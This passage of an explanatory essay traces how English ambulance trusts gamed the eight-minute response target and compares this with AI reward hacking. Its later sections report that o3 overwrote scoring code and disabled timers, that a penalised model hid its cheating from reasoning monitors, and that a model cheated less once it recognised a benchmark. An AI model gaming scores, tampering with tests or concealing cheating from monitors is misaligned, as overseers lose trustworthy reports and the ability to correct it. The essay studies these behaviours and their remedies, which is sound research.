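The National Audit Office thought the target had improved outcomes for the small proportion of patients who needed a very fast response. It cited 2006 University of Sheffield research on patients who were unconscious, not breathing or in acute chest pain. The research found that an eight-minute response significantly improved survival to discharge only for those in cardiac arrest, about 1% of all 999 patients. Only about 10% of callers had a life-threatening condition, but services put 29% of calls in Category A, so trusts were rushing to many people for whom a few minutes made little difference.

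### From Category B to the 2017 reform

On 1 April 2011 the Department abolished Category B and its target of reaching 95% of patients within 19 minutes. Only one of the 11 regional services had met that target in 2009–10. The Department kept the Category A targets but added clinical indicators, including how many cardiac arrest patients survived to leave hospital. Bevan and Hamblin had argued for outcome measures partly as a check on gaming. If a trust reports much faster responses but does not restore a heartbeat in more patients, the reported improvement should be investigated.

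In June 2012 the Department split Category A in two. Red 1 covered the most time-critical patients, such as those in cardiac arrest, and Red 2 covered the rest. The standard for both was still 75% within eight minutes, but the clock for Red 2 could start up to 60 seconds after the call connected. This gave call takers time to find out what was wrong before the dispatcher had to send a response. By 2015–16 England as a whole was missing both standards.

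During the winter of 2014–15, the South East Coast ambulance trust gave itself up to ten extra minutes to reassess some urgent calls from 111, the NHS telephone line for less serious problems. Monitor, the regulator of NHS foundation trusts, took action in October 2015 and criticised the trust for failing to assess the risk to patients properly. The trust accepted that the findings were serious and said it had been trying to protect its response to the sickest patients at a time of exceptional pressure.

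That defence has some logic, since a second assessment could free ambulances for people who needed them more if 111 staff were sending too many calls through as emergencies. But the trust acted without national approval and did not properly check what happened to the patients who waited. In the same winter, the government authorised trials elsewhere that also gave call takers more time before dispatch, and researchers monitored the results.

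Those trials became part of the Ambulance Response Programme. A University of Sheffield team that included Turner and Nicholl, who had studied Staffordshire in 2002, evaluated the programme using data on more than 14 million calls. They found no evidence that the extra time harmed patients, and services sent fewer vehicles to each incident. The trials were not randomised, so other changes in the services may have affected the results. But the drop in vehicles sent is what one would expect if the early clock start had been causing the waste.

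NHS England, the body that ran the health service, adopted the reform in July 2017. It replaced the eight-minute target with these standards, which still applied in 2026:

| Category | Type of call | Average response | 90% of responses within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-threatening, such as cardiac arrest | 7 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2 | Emergency, such as stroke or a suspected heart attack | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
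| 3 | Urgent | | 2 hours |
| 4 | Less urgent | | 3 hours |

For Category 1, the clock starts within 30 seconds of the call connecting. For the other categories, the call taker has up to four minutes to work out what is wrong before the clock starts, unless a vehicle sets off sooner. The clock therefore starts late again for most patients, as it did before 2008, but national rules now limit the delay.

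NHS England also changed when the clock stops. Under the old target, a paramedic in a car could stop it by arriving, even if the patient then waited a long time for an ambulance. NHS England estimated that this "hidden wait" affected more than a million patients a year. For Category 2 patients who need to go to hospital, the clock now runs until the vehicle that will take them there arrives.

Small edits to recorded times also have almost no effect on an average. Suppose a trust has 2,000 calls and staff cut 30 seconds from the records of 60 that were just over eight minutes. This would have raised the trust's result under the old target by three percentage points, but it lowers the average used in the new standard by less than one second. Moving a 20-minute response from Category 1 to Category 2 would still improve the trust's figures, because that time is very slow for Category 1 but ordinary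 for Category 2.

### Performance in 2026

Trusts have since missed the Category 2 standard, an average response of 18 minutes, by margins too large to hide by taking seconds off the recorded times of a few calls. The average was about 50 minutes in 2022–23. NHS England has set easier interim goals, averages of 30 minutes for 2025–26 and 25 minutes for 2026–27, but has not changed the formal standard.

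Other measures were improving by the spring of 2026. Over the year to March, control rooms answered 999 calls in just over three seconds on average, according to the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives' *National Ambulance Data Full Data to March 2026* (2026). Hospital handover delays of more than an hour were 23% lower than in March 2025, and delays of more than ten hours were 91% lower. These delays affect response times because a crew waiting outside a hospital cannot go to the next patient.

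Services were also settling 70% more calls a day by telephone in March 2026 than three years earlier, while the number of patients taken to hospital had risen by 11%. Good telephone advice can spare a patient an unnecessary journey and leave an ambulance free. But a call settled by telephone has no response time, so readers cannot tell from the published averages whether an ambulance should have been sent.

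## Bevan and Hood's account of gaming and the comparison with AI, 2006 to 2026

In 2006, the year the Department of Health caught six trusts misreporting, Bevan and Hood published a general explanation of why people game targets like this one. They compared the English health service's system, which they called "targets and terror", with that of the Soviet Union, where managers of state enterprises gamed planners' production targets for decades.

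Bevan and Hood argue that a government cares about some parts of a service more than others, and that it can measure some of these priorities well, some badly and some not at all. A government that manages by targets therefore assumes that the part it measures can stand for the whole. It also assumes either that most providers are honest and will remain so, which would keep gaming rare, or that the measures cover so much of what matters that gaming can do little harm. Even such broad coverage would not help against falsified data.

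The eight-minute target looked like a good performance measure. Bevan and Hamblin point out that a fast response to life-threatening emergencies is close to what people want from an ambulance service, and that services should collect the data anyway. Choosing a few measures for hospitals is much harder because they do so many different things. But even the ambulance target did not measure what crews did when they arrived or whether the patient lived.

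Adding more measures does not necessarily help. Bevan and Hood cite Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's economic model of how people respond when targets omit important parts of their work. In the model, neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent serious distortion.

### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

A ratchet effect arises when the centre bases next year's target on last year's results. Managers who expect to stay in their jobs then have a reason not to beat the target by much. A sensible Soviet director, for example, would beat the plan by 5%, but never by 25%. Bevan and Hood give no ambulance example. The ambulance target stayed at 75%, so trusts had little reason to hold back in order to keep later targets low.

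A fixed target for every provider tends to produce threshold effects. Providers below the target have a strong reason to improve, while those above it can let their performance slip, so results cluster around the target. Bevan and Hood say that ambulance trusts tried to meet the 75% target but not exceed it. The published figures only partly support this account. The worst trusts improved a great deal, but the best result in the country stayed between 86% and 88% from 2000–01 to 2004–05, with no sign of a decline at the very top.

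Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of something the target doesn't measure. In Bevan and Hood's ambulance example, patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases because of how the rules defined Category A. Their worst example is a hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

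Hospitals' gaming could also delay ambulances. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit for emergency departments.

Bevan and Hood treat edited response times as output distortion too, which blurs an important difference. Neglecting Category C patients at least lets a trust reach Category A patients sooner, but editing a record helps no patient.

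### Four kinds of provider

How much gaming there is depends on motive as well as opportunity, and Bevan and Hood sort providers into four types:

| Type | Behaviour | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Saints | Report their own failings unprompted | St George's in London, which suspended its own transplant work in 2000 after poor results |
| Honest triers | Do not volunteer failures, but do not fiddle the data | Bristol Royal Infirmary, which did not try to conceal high death rates in children's heart surgery |
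| Reactive gamers | Broadly share the government's goals, but game if they have a reason and a chance | Local health bodies that refused bookings more than 48 hours ahead, to meet a 48-hour target for seeing a family doctor |
| Rational maniacs | Reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing | Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients |

Most of the ambulance trusts that altered times look like reactive gamers, which fits CHI's explanation of pressure and "misplaced zeal". Bevan and Hood worry that targets push honest providers into this group. Suppose two trusts reach 73% of Category A calls on time and one edits its result to 76%. The honest trust gets two penalty points and the other gets none. After a few years, more trusts may decide to alter their results to avoid the penalties.

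Bevan and Hood cite studies in which between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures, with ambulance trusts at the top of the range. They think the ratings increased the share of gamers. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because nobody had systematically audited the data before or after the ratings began.

If the government does not know which type of provider it is dealing with, a reported 75% could mean four different things:

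- Crews are fast and the rest of the service is sound.
- Crews are fast, but something the government does not measure has suffered, as staff education did in Staffordshire.
- The trust has met the target and missed its purpose, for example by sending a paramedic in a car to stop the clock while the patient waits for an ambulance.
- The trust has missed the target and hidden this by manipulating the data.

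The headline figure does not distinguish between these four situations, but the government did not have to rely on it. CHI found altered records by looking at individual response times. The situations can also overlap, as in Staffordshire, which had faster ambulances, implausible records and neglected training.

### Remedies and their costs

Bevan and Hood's first suggestion is to make monitoring less predictable. Drivers may know where the speed cameras are, but not whether a particular camera is working or what speed triggers it. In the same way, a government could publish its procedures in advance and reveal the exact measures only afterwards. This would make the system somewhat less open, which Bevan and Hood think is acceptable. Managers would also find it hard to plan for a standard they could not see. For ambulances, an easy compromise is to publish the target but not say which records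 auditors will check.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) describe the same trade-off in AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. Disclosing the measure that a system optimises can make gaming easier, but without disclosure outsiders cannot properly understand how the system works.

Another remedy is to audit the data. Bevan and Hood suspect that the government didn't much want to check the figures that trusts supplied, since accurate ones might have looked worse. They recommend something like an independent office for performance data. This would add another inspectorate to a health service that already had more than 20. It would also detect only false data, not surplus vehicles or ambulances moved to towns.

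Goodhart's law can also apply to statistical checks. Researchers found that a test applied to past death records would have identified Shipman in 1988. Bevan and Hood argue that if he had known the threshold, he would probably have kept his killings below it, while innocent doctors came under suspicion. Similarly, ambulance trust staff who knew that CHI looked for a sudden drop in responses after eight minutes could have chosen which times to edit so that the numbers fell smoothly.

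Their third suggestion is to inspect in person. Studies of nursing homes in the United States and Australia found that staff gave inspectors a useful tip on nearly every visit. The ambulance case supports this, since CHI first came across altered times during its reviews of trusts, and whistle-blowers prompted the 2006 audit. But visits take time and depend on staff being willing to talk. Meeting people face to face can also fail to reveal wrongdoing, as it did for Shipman's patients. Bevan and Hood expected all three remedies to reduce gaming but not end it.

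### Pressure and gaming

Bevan and Hamblin reply to critics of star ratings that people are unlikely to take a measure seriously if it gives nobody a reason to game it. But they also conclude, as Bevan and Hood did in 2006, that a system of targets needs defences against gaming from the start.

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. In Wisconsin, the researcher Judith Hibbard and her colleagues studied a public report that ranked 24 hospitals by quality of care. These hospitals made greater efforts to improve than hospitals whose managers received a private report or no report. They did not lose patients to better-rated competitors, and their managers had not expected them to, so the most likely motive was reputation. In Scotland, officials published hospital results without ranking them, and staff rarely used the data.

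New York published death rates after heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. By 1992 its death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, was the lowest of any American state. But publication gave surgeons a reason to turn away difficult cases.

So pressure can produce real improvement and gaming together, but that does not make gaming a good sign. East Anglia overstated its response times before star ratings existed, which suggests that even fairly weak pressure can be enough to cause gaming.

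### How writers on AI use the paper

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that AI is especially exposed to Goodhart's law because developers train a model to improve a numerical score, which makes the measure the target from the outset. They cite Bevan and Hood for the three kinds of gaming and give examples from hospital emergency departments, including cancelled operations and trolleys that staff reclassified as beds. They mention ambulances only as places where patients waited to enter a hospital, and do not discuss response times.

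They also simplify one of the figures. They write that 90% of patients waited less than four hours according to official numbers, compared with 69% according to a survey. In Bevan and Hood's paper, the official claim was that 139 of 158 hospital trusts had reached 90%. The gap is still large, but it is not exactly 90% against 69%.

Thomas and Uminsky write mainly about systems that mix people and algorithms, such as video recommendations. They mention "reward hacking", in which an algorithm gets a high score in an unintended way, but they do not say that hospital managers and AI models game in the same way. One remedy they propose is using many measures. Star ratings used many, but ambulance trusts still improved most on the eight-minute target, one of the few that could leave a trust with no stars if it failed that target alone.

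Later AI papers still do not discuss ambulance response times. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) cites Bevan and Hood in passing for the general point that people game metrics. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of training models on invented documents, includes a partly fictional history of specification gaming that features the four-hour hospital target. Ambulance response times are arguably a closer match for what AI models now do.

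### Which methods resemble specification gaming

How well the comparison works depends on the method:

| Ambulance method | Is the record true? | Does it break the rules? | Closest AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ambulances from the countryside to towns | Yes | No | Specification gaming |
| Starting the clock late | Doubtful or false | Sometimes | Either, depending on the rule |
| Changing a call's category afterwards to fit the response time | No | Yes | Tampering with the measurement |
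| Editing a late response to look on time | No | Yes | Tampering with the measurement |

Moving ambulances to towns is the clearest case of specification gaming. The trust obeys the rule and reports true times, but rural patients wait longer, which the target's designers probably did not intend. Thomas and Uminsky mention a program that played the board game Go and learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it. The program also stayed within the rules, but moving ambulances did at least get faster help to patients in towns.

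A late clock start is harder to classify. Until 2008 the official clock started only once the call taker had certain details from the caller. A call taker who was slow to decide that these details were complete was exploiting a loose definition, while a control-room system that waited for a full diagnosis was breaching it. An accidental difference between the times on two computers was not gaming, though it could make the published figure just as wrong.

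Editing a record to make a late response look on time is tampering. Whether it is also specification gaming depends on the objective. The government told trusts to reach patients within eight minutes, so a trust that edited its records had not met even the letter of the target. In AI training, however, the recorded score is the objective that shapes the model's behaviour, so a model that raises its score by editing it directly has met the objective.

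"Hitting the target and missing the point" is therefore a good description of moving ambulances but not of editing times, because the ambulances whose times were edited had missed the target as well. Bevan and Hamblin find the edits less troubling than the loose definitions of the clock and Category A. That seems right for the national figures, which the edits changed only slightly.

### Models that interfere with their own tests

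METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the closest AI parallel to a misleading clock. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3 instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish, so its program seemed to take almost no time. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring code with a version that always gave full marks, which is closer to editing the records.

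METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks, but in every run of one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Overall, it was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. One possible reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, much as ambulance trusts knew exactly how the government would score them. Another is that RE-Bench tasks may be harder. METR thinks it may have missed many cases.

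METR also told o3 not to cheat, but o3 still planned to cheat in most runs of the task METR tested. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. The people METR paid to do the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in this way. It also noticed that, on rare occasions, people failed to start their clocks on time.

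Punishing visible cheating may make cheating harder to find. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in the reasoning a model writes out before answering. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

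If the model cheated 100 times at the start and the total rose in line with those signs, it would have cheated 126 times at the end. Cases not mentioned in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who just searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was disappearing. Google did not use this small run for any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, cheating was still mentioned there about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

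CHI's statistical test also could not detect clocks that started late. But there is no good evidence that trusts switched from editing times to starting clocks late to avoid detection, because nobody has established when the clock problems began.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Some of the improvement may depend on models recognising a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same line added, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. If this holds up, Bevan and Hood's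 case for unpredictable monitoring applies to models too, but the tests would have to look like ordinary work.

### Managers and models

Ambulance managers knew what the target was for. METR thinks older AI systems may have gamed their objectives because they did not understand what their designers wanted, but this explanation does not fit o3 well. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-processor task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

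Managers feared for their jobs, whereas o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests. METR attributes o3's behaviour to its training, in which similar tricks had earned high scores, making the model more likely to use them later. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

Similar selection could have happened in the health service. If managers who honestly reported poor results lost their jobs more often than managers who gamed, the share who gamed would have grown even if no individual changed their behaviour. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened.

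The Department could ask trusts to discipline their staff. Developers cannot discipline a model in that sense, but they can retrain it or repair the test. METR suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring code instead of punishing the model for using it, much as the Department got suppliers to lock the control-room software after 2006. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to confine what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, then delete those parameters after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could prevent even kinds of cheating that the monitors had missed.

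Researchers can also repeat an experiment on a model many times and change one sentence of its instructions, as METR did. Nobody could rerun 2002 in Wiltshire without star ratings to see whether staff would still have edited the times. But many people in an ambulance trust can see what their colleagues are doing, and some may report it.
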